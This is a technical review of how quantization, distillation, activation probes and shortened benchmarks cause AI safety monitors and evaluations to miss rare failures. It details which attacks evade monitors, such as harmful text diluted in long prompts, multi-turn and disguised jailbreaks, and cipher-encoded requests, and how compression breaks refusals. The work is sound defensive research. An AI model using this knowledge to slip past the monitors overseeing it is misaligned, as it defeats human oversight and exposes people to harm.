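*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten language models with 50 quantized versions on 13 tests of social bias. When the original model was very uncertain about an answer, the answer changed 10% to 20% of the time, while confident answers changed less than 2% of the time on most tests. Training models to be less certain before quantizing them led to more changed answers, so uncertainty seems to be a cause of the changes. Models with 4-bit weights changed four to six times as many answers as those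 with 8-bit weights. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

After compression, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased on tests where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Within a single model, bias could worsen by as much as 18.6% for some social groups and improve by 14.1% for others, which is another case of errors cancelling between slices. The 21% figure is less certain than the others because it comes from free-form answers labelled by Llama-Guard-3, and Hua and colleagues found that Llama-Guard-3 raised many false alarms on two of their other free-form tests.

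Compression damage is not always uneven. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that quantization shifted the probability of a "yes" answer by similar amounts for all the social groups tested, and that it reduced toxic output without disadvantaging particular groups. But quantization also widened the differences between groups in the text that models generated. A small, even shift in probabilities can still change which answer is most likely, so a developer should test the final verdicts as well as the scores behind them.

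Some quantized models fail even on blatantly harmful requests. This would be unexpected if quantization mainly changed uncertain verdicts, because a quantized monitor should then still catch blatant requests and miss only some of the disguised ones. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six small language models in up to eight compressed formats, for 51 combinations including one baseline per model. For each combination, it measured the quality of ordinary answers and how often the model refused plainly harmful requests. In nine combinations, quality rose or fell by no more than two points, while the refusal rate fell by at least ten points.

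The worst case was a Llama model with a billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ, a popular method. Its score for similarity to reference answers rose by 8.5 points, while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. Seven of the eleven models quantized with GPTQ or a similar method, AWQ, showed the pattern. None of the models in a different 4-bit format did, so a developer can't predict the effect from the number of bits alone.

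Measuring the wrong thing hides these failures more than averaging does. A 68-point drop in refusals means the failure is common, and any direct test of refusal would reveal it. The exact sizes of the drops are also uncertain, because phrase matching and a language-model judge gave refusal rates up to 65 points apart for the same model. However, when Kadadekar had a second, stronger judge relabel 11,470 answers, none of the dangerous combinations changed category. No model had more than about 7 billion parameters, and all the tests used single requests in English.

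Pruning can break refusals as well. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that refusals in a model that takes images and text broke down sharply between 30% and 50% pruning, while 4-bit quantization preserved them better. This agrees with Hooker and colleagues' preference for quantization, but Kadadekar's results show that choosing quantization does not guarantee safety.

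Quantization can also undo very specific training. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work in which models trained to withhold sensitive information revealed up to 83% of it after quantization. The paper attributes this to quantization methods minimising the error in reconstructing the original network's computations, without giving more weight to behaviours that are more important to keep. The distillation loss has the same weakness.

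Examining a network's internal states may not reveal the damage either. Kadadekar compared the direction associated with refusing in each model's internal states before and after quantization. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed above 0.97 in every model tested, including those whose refusals had collapsed.

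## What do distilled monitors and activation probes miss?

Studies of distilled monitors and activation probes mostly report how close the average score comes to that of a larger monitor. Several also break down results by language, harm category or type of input, which shows where performance drops. A distilled monitor or probe trained on the larger monitor's verdicts also learns the larger monitor's mistakes, and comparing the two won't reveal them.

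### Distilled monitors

The student that Lee and colleagues distilled from Llama-Guard-3 had a higher mean F1 than its teacher, but the results varied a good deal across the four test sets. AUPRC in this table is the area under the precision-recall curve, so like AUROC it covers every threshold.

| Test set | Teacher F1 | Student F1 | Teacher AUPRC | Student AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.806 | 0.724 | 0.887 | 0.879 |
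| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.482 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.685 | 0.758 | 0.813 | 0.827 |

The student scored higher than the teacher on two datasets and lower on two, and its large gain on ToxicChat raised the mean most. On OpenAI Moderation it lost eight points of F1 but less than one point of AUPRC, so it ranks those inputs about as well as the teacher. A different threshold would probably recover much of the lost F1.

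The training loss shows how a teacher's mistakes reach the student. Lee and colleagues got their best results when they rounded the teacher's probability of harm to 0 or 1. The KL term then becomes −log q(t), where t is the teacher's verdict and q(t) is the probability that the student gives to it. For the 100,000 generated instructions, the yes/no label is also the teacher's verdict, so both terms are the same and the whole loss is

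−log q(t)

On these examples the student has nothing else to learn from, and every error by the teacher becomes a target. The rest of the training data, from WildGuardMix, has its own label c. With λ at 0.5, the loss there is

−½ log q(t) − ½ log q(c)

If the teacher and the label disagree, the training loss is lowest when the student gives each answer a probability of one half. Independent labels therefore reduce the effect of the teacher's errors on the student but don't eliminate it. They may also explain why the student beats its teacher on the WildGuardMix test set, since the student's training labels came from the same source as that test set.

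Both the teacher and the student failed on CipherChat, a set of 25 harmful instructions and answers written in character codes, with AUPRC below 0.5. A test of the student's fidelity to the teacher could look reassuring on such inputs, because two monitors agree when they miss the same prompts. After a little extra training on CipherChat, the teacher still did badly, but the student's AUPRC rose above 0.9, so it was evidently large enough to detect these attacks. However, the set has only 25 examples, and the student might have missed them whichever teacher it learned from.

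Lee and colleagues also trained a prompt generator to produce text that the student would score as harmful, then had the teacher, Llama-Guard-3, score 1,024 of the results. The student's average score during training was 0.83, and the teacher's average afterwards was 0.82. Two older small classifiers, which had not learned from Llama-Guard-3, gave 0.84 in training, but the teacher scored their generators' prompts at 0.00 because the generators had learned to produce text that those classifiers overrate. This is a demanding test for false alarms, but it doesn't cover attackers who search for harmful prompts that the student scores low.

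### Losses by language

Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, built a monitor that runs on a phone. They removed a quarter of the layers from a Llama model with about a billion parameters, stored its weights in 4 bits, and trained it to imitate Llama Guard 3-8B by minimising

E[ cross-entropy(student's output, teacher's output) ]

averaged over the training data. Distillation added 1.3 points of F1 compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The finished monitor takes up 0.4 GB, against 2.8 GB for the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B and 14.9 GB for the teacher. Fedorov and colleagues describe its scores as comparable or superior to those of the 1B model.

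| Language | F1: teacher | F1: 1B | F1: compressed | FPR: teacher | FPR: 1B | FPR: compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.943 | 0.939 | 0.873 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.847 | 3.2% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.873 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 3.8% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.855 | 2.3% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
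| Portuguese | 0.860 | 0.798 | 0.844 | 6.0% | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.871 | 0.815 | 0.782 | 5.0% | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.890 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 3.4% | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.915 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 4.8% | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.859 | 0.851 | 4.0% | 8.2% | 10.6% |

The compressed model's mean F1 is less than a point below the 1B model's, but F1 fell by 6.6 points in French, 4.2 in Indonesian and 3.3 in Hindi, and rose by 4.6 in Portuguese. Fedorov and colleagues write that the compressed model equals or beats the 1B model's F1 in five of the eight languages other than English. Their figures show four, including a tie in Italian, and the compressed model's false positive rate isn't lower than the 1B model's in any of the eight.

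F1 and FPR together also give recall, if we know the number b of harmless test inputs per harmful one:

recall = F1 · (1 + b · FPR) / (2 − F1)

Assuming equal numbers of inputs that should and shouldn't be flagged, recall in German rose from about 79% to 83% as false alarms more than doubled. A lower threshold would have roughly the same effect, and a developer could raise it again. In French, recall fell from about 90% to 83% while false alarms rose sixfold, and no change of threshold can fix both. These recall figures are illustrative because Fedorov and colleagues don't report the mix of test inputs in each language. They also don't report the number of inputs, so small differences between languages could be noise.

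### Is the teacher a ceiling?

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used the same 8-billion-parameter teacher to train a range of students small enough to run without a graphics processor. The teacher labelled about 97,000 prompts as safe or as belonging to one of seven harm categories. The test set had 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts with labels from other sources, so it could reveal the teacher's mistakes as well as the students'.

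| Monitor | Parameters | Harmful prompts missed | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 1,520 (26.4%) | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 1,683 (29.2%) | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 1,319 (22.9%) | 10.3% |

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues call the teacher "a ceiling" because the students learn its blind spots, and note that roughly a quarter of harmful prompts got past every model in this comparison. A student can still exceed the teacher's recall, as DistilBERT did, though with twice as many false alarms. Smaller students can do much worse, and one with about 4 million parameters missed half of the harmful prompts.

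The Qwen student missed 1,683 prompts and its teacher missed 1,520. The student's misses could include all of the teacher's or none of them, so replacing the teacher with the student could add anywhere from 163 to 1,683 misses on prompts the teacher caught. Only a prompt-by-prompt comparison would show the actual number.

Nearly every model did poorly on one category, harmful advice. Recall was about 14% for both the teacher and a student with 4 million parameters. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute this to how the category is defined, since a two-thousandfold difference in size didn't matter. Their explanation is plausible, but every model they compared either belongs to the Llama Guard family or learned from Llama Guard's labels. A blind spot inherited from Llama Guard would produce the same result. Testing a monitor from an unrelated developer would help to separate the two explanations.

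The researchers found some of the teacher's errors by using datasets where they already knew the answer. Two datasets contain only harmful prompts, yet the teacher marked about 240 of these as safe. It also missed personal information in many of the 1,711 records that deliberately included it. The researchers corrected these labels or dropped the prompts, but this barely changed the scores of the one student they tested it on. That's unsurprising because the corrections affected less than 3% of the training labels, and a developer shouldn't expect this kind of fix to raise an average score much.

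Their clearest result supports the earlier argument that a small student gives up whatever contributes least to the average loss. Self-harm accounts for only about 1,300 of the 97,000 prompts. To compensate, da Cruz Filho and colleagues multiplied the loss on positive examples of each category by

√(examples outside the category / examples inside it)

with a maximum of 12. For self-harm this is √(95,700 / 1,300), or about 8.6. When they removed the weights, the smallest student's F1 on self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20, and its recall over all harmful prompts fell from 49% to 26%. False alarms also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, so part of the drop in recall came from a student that had become less inclined to flag anything.

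### How a probe loses a short passage

The simplest linear probe averages its token scores, so if k of the n tokens are harmful and score a, and the others score b, the result is

(k/n) · a + (1 − k/n) · b

Suppose a probe averages its token scores and flags any prompt whose average is above 0. Harmful tokens score 4 and harmless ones score −1. A harmful passage of 200 tokens in an 800-token prompt gives an average of 0.25, so the probe flags it. The same passage in a 100,000-token prompt gives −0.99, so the probe misses it. The harmful tokens still score 4 each, but the 99,800 harmless ones outweigh them.

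Cunningham, Peng and colleagues addressed this with a moving average:

mⱼ = ½ · sⱼ + ½ · mⱼ₋₁

where sⱼ is the score of token j. The final score is the highest value that m reaches anywhere in the prompt. In the example above, five harmful tokens in a row bring m from −1 to 3.84, however long the rest of the prompt is. They also tried adding a question at the end of the prompt, asking whether it contained dangerous biological information, and reading only the last token's state. The language model then does the work of gathering evidence from the whole prompt, at an extra cost of about 3%.

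An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. This delays dilution but doesn't prevent it, because the weights must still add up to one. If 20 harmful tokens each get 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, they make up 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Kramár and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe has several scoring heads, takes the highest-scoring token for each, and adds up the results. Length can't dilute a maximum, but it gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token has an independent chance p of triggering the probe, the chance of a false alarm over n tokens is

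1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, this is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens have related scores, so real rates will rise more slowly. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues also built a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This makes one odd token less likely to trigger the probe, and at most nine others can dilute a harmful one.

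### Which changes in input do probes survive?

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared their probes with dedicated classifiers of several sizes on requests about biological weapons. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses about 0.6% of the main model's compute. The moving-average probe and the probe with an added question both did better than a classifier that uses 2% of that compute and worse than one that uses 9%. The moving-average probe uses only about 0.1%. Human attackers wrote some of the test prompts, but they were trying to beat a different monitor.

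Kramár and colleagues tested more kinds of change in the inputs. They hid requests for help with cyberattacks among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. They also tested conversations that turn malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had disguised.

| Monitor | Weighted error | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
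|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Window probe (selected) | 2.64% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Mean probe | 6.18% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Moving-average probe | 8.63% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |

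The window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, solved most of the problem with long prompts even though it was trained only on short ones. It missed the same share of short attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full tool, and did better on long attacks and known jailbreaks. But it missed about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks. A developer could not have inferred this from the two tools' weighted errors of 2.64% and 2.04%.

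The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, compared with 3% for the window probe, but its weighted error was only 0.9 points higher. Its weighted error was also lower than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model that missed 55% of long attacks. Someone choosing between the attention probe and Gemini by weighted error would therefore pick the attention probe, which missed more long attacks.

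The moving-average probe detected the most attacks of any monitor in the table for three of the five attack types, yet it had the worst weighted error. It raised false alarms on 13.6% of long harmless prompts and on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The researchers had set its threshold on short prompts, where a maximum over tokens has few chances to cause a false alarm. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had ranked this design well above the mean probe, but it ranks below the mean probe on Kramár and colleagues' weighted error. The two groups used different inputs and scores, and Kramár and colleagues penalise false alarms on ordinary traffic heavily.

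Training on long prompts also works for long attacks. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of them. It still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks and 36% of disguised ones, so training on one kind of unusual input did not fix the failures on other kinds.

Improving a probe's score can make it miss more of the rare cases that the score leaves out. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to improve on the attention probe. The score they optimized did not include known jailbreaks. One early design cut the weighted test error from 3.53% to 2.87% but missed 42% of known jailbreaks, compared with 2.4% for the original probe. A later design missed 11%.

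Kramár and colleagues' choice among training runs had a similar limitation. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest error on a validation set of short, single-turn prompts. Other runs often did much better on the full test set, and the researchers suggest that more varied validation data might have identified those runs.

### Probes that learn from another monitor

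By late 2026, developers had much more data for training probes. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the company Reflection AI trained a probe on over a million labelled passages from AI agents' work. The probe carries a small memory from token to token, so each score can reflect earlier messages. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations, and 65.0% with one meant to flag 1%. Kimi K3, a large language model that judged each passage in a single call, caught 72.7% and 27.7%, respectively.

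These figures measure the probe's fidelity to its full tool, not its recall of actual harm. The full tool is a more elaborate procedure in which a language model answers a series of policy questions about each passage. It supplied the labels for both training and testing, so any harm the procedure overlooks counts as harmless in the test. Alfano and colleagues also excluded passages for which the procedure gave no clear result, which removes many of the hardest cases. In otherwise harmful conversations, they inspected passages that the probe had flagged but the procedure had labeled harmless, and found that many did appear harmful. The procedure therefore misses some harm that the probe catches.

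The results also depend on where the conversations came from. At the stricter setting, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful conversations that the researchers had generated but only 72.7% of those from real deployment. At the looser setting, it caught 97.8% and 92.5%. A developer who tested only on generated conversations would have expected the stricter setting to miss about 8% of harmful conversations, but it missed about 27% of those from real deployment.

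On single requests, the probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.962 against 0.957 for the best of three language models. However, all three language models did better than the probe when Alfano and colleagues counted only false positive rates up to 10%. The differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, but this is another case in which the monitor with the higher AUROC may be worse at usable thresholds.

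Alfano and colleagues then replayed successful attacks on the model that the probe monitors. With the probe, the share of attack attempts that succeeded undetected fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The reduction was smaller when counted by goal, which matters because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. Attackers had achieved 77 of 88 harmful goals without the probe, and for 16 of those 77, at least one successful attack still went undetected. The attackers had no feedback from the probe, so they could not adapt to it.

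In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested whether a probe trained on a guard model's labels for one model's answers can monitor another model. Different models' internal states aren't directly comparable, so the researchers described each state by its angular distances from the states that 600 reference prompts produce in the same model. They then trained probes to predict whether Llama-Guard-3-8B would classify a model's answer as unsafe.

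On BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts, an ordinary probe reached an AUROC of 96.5% on the model it was trained for. The portable version reached 94.9% on its own model and 86.4% when moved to another. On ToxicChat, the corresponding figures were 88.6%, 87.5% and 83.6%. Bakker and Louizos report that a transferred safety probe keeps 85% of its AUROC above chance overall, and that recall at an FPR of 10% falls more than AUROC does.

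For models outside the original group, AUROC on BeaverTails ranged from 57.5% to 79.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest figure has a standard error of 12.6 points. These newer models gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% to 4.8% of the prompts, or about two to ten cases in a test set of 200. A monitor's misses are harder to measure on safer models because there are fewer unsafe answers to test it on.

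### Predicting semantic entropy

The semantic entropy probes of Kossen, Han and colleagues are the clearest example of amortization in this group, since each one predicts from a single answer what the full procedure calculates from about ten. Kossen and colleagues measured the AUROC with which the probes separate high-entropy questions from low-entropy ones, and how well the probes' scores predict wrong answers, which is what a developer ultimately cares about. On question sets unlike the training data, the entropy probes generally performed better than probes trained to predict correctness directly, but the full procedure was usually more accurate than the entropy probes.

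Both measures are averages over questions, so they don't show which kinds of question the probe gets wrong. They also can't reveal errors in the entropy calculation. If a model gives the same false answer ten times, the entropy is zero, and a probe that perfectly imitates the full procedure will rate the answer as reliable.

Disagreement doesn't always mean the probe is wrong, however, because ten samples give a noisy estimate of entropy. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. All ten samples will agree about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the calculated entropy will then be zero even though the true value is 0.33. A probe that learns from many similar questions can average out some of this noise. A developer could check whether the probe or the full procedure is wrong by rerunning the full procedure with more samples on the questions where they disagree.

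### Requests that the model would answer

A monitor prevents more harm by catching a request that the model would answer than one it would refuse. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measures recall separately for the two groups. Karne sampled eight responses from the language model Gemma-4-31B to each of 647 harmful requests and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once.

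The model answered only 60 of the 647 requests (9.3%) as originally written. A monitor could miss all 60 and still have a recall of 90.7%. To study more such cases, Karne tested several versions of each request that kept its aim. The figures below are for the version the model answered most often, 340 times out of 647. Each monitor's threshold flags 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
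|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

AUROC was at least 0.85 for five of the seven monitors, yet only one caught more than half of the answered requests. The first four are full-size guards, so the problem isn't specific to shortcuts. But the last three, which read the model's internal states, caught refused requests about three times as often as answered ones, while the ratio was 2.1 or less for every guard except Llama Guard 3.

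This could mislead a developer who wanted to replace Qwen3Guard with the linear probe. The probe has a higher AUROC, and its recall over all 647 requests is 43%, compared with 40% for Qwen3Guard. On the 340 requests that the model answered, however, the probe's recall is 21%, compared with 26% for Qwen3Guard. That gap is modest for a sample of this size, but the probe's apparent improvement comes entirely from requests that the model would have refused anyway.

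Karne's measurements of the model's internal states suggest why. Latent Guard scores a request by how closely the model's internal state resembles its states on known harmful prompts. On this measure, refused requests were at least 3.1 standard deviations above the harmless average, while answered ones were only 1.2 to 1.5 above. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate was 2.1, between the two groups. A monitor that relies on the same signal as the model's refusals will tend to fail when the refusals do. Monitors of different kinds also shared failures. In 15 of 21 pairs, both missed the same request more often than independent errors would predict.

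Karne looked at 344 requests that the model had refused in one version and answered in another. For 297 of them, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful, which is evidence against the objection that the answered requests were milder. Flagging a refused request still has some value because it can help a developer identify a malicious user, and this is a reason to report both kinds of recall.

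Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on several versions each of 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests. On requests held back for testing, recall on harmful requests that the model answers rose from 24% to 89%. False alarms did not increase on ordinary harmless prompts, but they rose from 0.4% to 9.4% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A developer who measured false alarms only on ordinary prompts would have missed this increase.

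Karne reduced the XSTest rate to 4.8% by adding harmless requests with alarming words to the training data and penalising changes to the guard's scores on harmless text. Recall on answered requests stayed about the same, at 88%, but recall on a separate set of persuasive harmful prompts fell from 36% to 23%. A more obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from an existing benchmark. In a simpler version of the training, this reduced recall on answered requests to 4%, well below the original guard's.

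## Does a subsampled safety evaluation still see rare failures?

An evaluation can lose rare failures more simply than a monitor can. When a developer shortens a benchmark, the prompts that would have revealed a failure may not be in the part that remains. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and wrote down the goal that they share:

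L(θ_short, θ_full) ≤ ε, at a lower cost

Here θ_full is the result of running the full evaluation, usually a model's mean score or its rank among other models. θ_short is the estimate from the shortened version, L measures the difference between the two, and ε is the largest difference the developer will accept. A subset can keep this difference within ε without containing any of the prompts on which a model does something dangerous.

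### How to shorten a benchmark

The simplest method is to run the model on a random sample of items and report its mean score. For a model that passes 80% of items, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points with 50 items and 2.8 with 200.

Most other methods predict a new target model's score from the results of source models that have already been run on the whole benchmark. Clustering methods describe each item by which source models passed it and group items with similar patterns. The developer runs the target model on the most central item in each group and weights the result by the group's size.

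Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, gives each model an ability and each item its own parameters. The chance that model m passes item i is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ · θₘ + βᵢ))

where θₘ is the model's ability, αᵢ sets how strongly the result depends on ability, and βᵢ makes the item harder or easier. The developer estimates α and β from the source models and θ from the target model's results on the subset, then uses the formula to predict its results on the remaining items. Maia Polo and colleagues' tinyBenchmarks combines IRT with clustering.

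Regression methods fit an equation that predicts each source model's full score directly from its results on the subset, then apply that equation to the target model. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, also choose the subset to suit the equation. They add items one at a time, preferring those that are informative about the full score and overlap little with the items already chosen. In practice this favours items of medium difficulty.

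All these methods can easily drop an item that would reveal a new kind of failure. If every source model passed the item, clustering groups it with the easiest items, and neither IRT nor regression can use it to distinguish strong models from weak ones. Past results then give the developer no reason to keep it, even if the next model would fail it badly.

Choosing items by their text avoids this dependence on past results. Yao and colleagues look for the subset A that maximises

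Σᵢ max w(i, j), with j in A

where i runs over the whole benchmark and w(i, j) is the similarity between prompts i and j. But five unusual prompts in a benchmark of 2,000 account for only five terms of this sum, so a small subset may score higher by covering the common kinds of prompt more closely.

### Predicting stronger models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each benchmark. For every method, each target model was run on only 50 items. In one experiment, a random three-quarters of the models were sources and the rest were targets. In the other, the sources were the weaker half of the models and the targets were the top 30%, as when a developer evaluates a model better than its predecessors. The table gives the average error in percentage points for six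 of the methods.

| Method | Targets similar to sources | Targets stronger than sources |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, mean score | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Clustering, weighted mean | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| IRT combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Among similar models, random sampling with regression reduced the error by 37.2%, averaged over the benchmarks. Searching through 10,000 random subsets raised the reduction to 42.1%, so careful selection added little. On stronger models, both regression methods did far worse than the plain mean. A regression fitted to weak models has no examples of high scores and tends to predict scores that are too low.

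Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that still beat the plain mean on average, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It starts from the mean score on the tested items and adds a correction for how easy those items seem to be:

estimate = s̄ + (1 − n/N) · (p̄_untested − p̄_tested)

Here s̄ is the target model's mean score on the n tested items, N is the number of items in the benchmark, and the two p̄ terms are the target's mean predicted scores on the untested and tested items. A regression fitted on the tested items predicts the target's result on each item from the source models' results on that item. Suppose a model scores 90% on 200 items out of 2,000, and its mean predicted score is 88% on those items and 85% on the others. The tested items were probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate falls to 90 + 0.9 × (85 − 88) = 87.3%.

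AIPW is less sensitive to bad predictions because it uses them only to correct the plain mean of the tested items. The correction is the average prediction for all items minus the average prediction for the tested items. If every prediction is ten points too low, the error cancels. If every item has the same prediction, the correction is zero and the estimate is the plain mean. Because the tested items are a random sample, the two averages converge as the sample grows, so the estimate approaches the true score even if the predictor is bad.

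The gain still depends on the predictor. AIPW removes at most a share ρ² / (1 + n/N) of the plain mean's variance, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results. With a correlation of 0.5 and a small sample, it removes at most about a quarter of the variance, which reduces the typical error by about 13%. In the experiments, AIPW reduced error by 30.4% on similar models and 12.6% on stronger ones. With 200 items instead of 50, the reduction on stronger models was 2.3%.

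Zhang and colleagues write that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method. Their average errors support this for stronger models but not for similar ones, where regression with 50 items was off by 2.9 points and random sampling with 100 items by 3.3.

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test in May 2026 on seven benchmarks, using 30 source models and a tenth of each benchmark's items. For models similar to the sources, their own method had the lowest error, at 1.9 points, compared with 3.0 for AIPW and 3.5 for the plain mean. When they used the weaker half of the models to predict the top 30%, their method's error rose to 11.4 points, while AIPW's was 3.6 and the plain mean's was 3.8. The rank correlation between predicted and true scores also fell from 0.95 to 0.65 for their method but stayed near 0.88 for the plain mean. The data came from a leaderboard that Zhang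 and colleagues had already processed, so this confirms the result for new methods more than for new data. Holding out a whole family of models, such as all those from one developer, barely changed the error, so the larger errors seem to arise because the predicted models are stronger than the sources, not merely unfamiliar.

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that careful selection is hardly worthwhile. Its method chooses each item to reduce uncertainty about the full score, and it beat random sampling even when the target models were the ten best. This worked when nearly every item had its own pattern of results across the source models. When many items shared a pattern, choosing items at random worked better, and the method does so by default in that case.

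But *BayesAME* still estimates the mean score. The method treats all items with the same pattern of past results as equally informative, so it cannot distinguish a severe item from a trivial one if every source model passed both. It also stops testing once its estimate of the mean is stable and precise enough, which can happen before it has run any severe items.

### A good total from bad parts

Since errors in different capabilities can cancel, an estimate of the overall score can look nearly perfect while every capability is badly estimated. Yao and colleagues therefore measure two errors:

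overall error = |ŝ − s| / s

capability error = average over capabilities c of |ŝ_c − s_c| / s_c

where s is a true score and ŝ its estimate. Suppose a model's true score is 80% on refusing requests about weapons and 80% on protecting personal data, and a subset gives 90% and 70%. The overall error is zero and the capability error is 12.5%.

In a less extreme case from their results, using 200 prompts, a method that favours sets of dissimilar prompts had the lowest overall error of the 14 methods compared, at 4.8%, against 7.9% for random sampling. But its capability error was 20.2%, against 17.4% for random sampling. The uncertainty on the 20.2% is large, so the method may not be worse than random sampling on capability error, but there is no sign that it is better. The method that Yao and colleagues recommend, which maximises the sum of similarities above, did better than random sampling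 on both measures, with an overall error of 5.3% and a capability error of 11.3%. Even the capability error is an average over everything within a capability, so it would hardly change if the subset left out a handful of severe items.

### Five items out of 2,000

Suppose a safety suite has 2,000 items, and five of them would reveal a severe failure, such as giving working instructions for a weapon. The model fails these five and 95 less serious items, so its full score is 95%. The developer runs a random 200. The chance that the sample contains none of the five is

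(1800/2000) × (1799/1999) × (1798/1998) × (1797/1997) × (1796/1996) ≈ 0.59

So 59% of the time the developer gets no evidence of the severe failure. Another 33% of the time, the sample contains exactly one of the five items, which the developer might dismiss as a fluke.

The five failures barely change the mean. If the model had passed all five items, its full score would have been 95.25% instead of 95%. The standard error of the mean from 200 items is about 1.5 points, six times that difference. A better estimator of the mean, such as AIPW, wouldn't help, because it uses the same random sample and its predictor predicts that the target model will pass items that every source model passed. To reduce the chance of missing all five to 5%, the developer would have to run about 900 items, or 45% of the suite.

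This calculation assumes that the model fails each severe item every time. Language models usually generate their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same prompt safely once and dangerously the next time. If each of the five items reveals the failure in one response out of five, a developer who collects one response to each of 200 random items will see none of these failures about 90% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three responses and that a small group of pairs accounted for most of the failures, while the average scores by category still looked high.

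### What K2-V2's overall score shows

*K2-V2* (2025) describes an open language model with 70 billion parameters from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. To test its safety, the developers sampled 200 prompts from each of 72 datasets. The model gave the desired response to 12,702 of 14,700 prompts, or 86.41%. (Seventy-two samples of 200 would make 14,400, so the description must be slightly off somewhere.)

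The estimated average score over these datasets is 86.41%, with a margin of error of roughly half a point. This average is hard to interpret because some datasets contain harmful requests that the model should refuse, while others contain harmless requests that it should answer. The model scored 0.11 on OR-Bench, which consists of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and 0.41 on a similar set. With 200 prompts from each, these two sets account for about 296 of the 1,998 failures, or 15%. An update that fixed all 178 or so failures on OR-Bench but caused as many new harmful answers elsewhere would leave the overall score at 86.41%.

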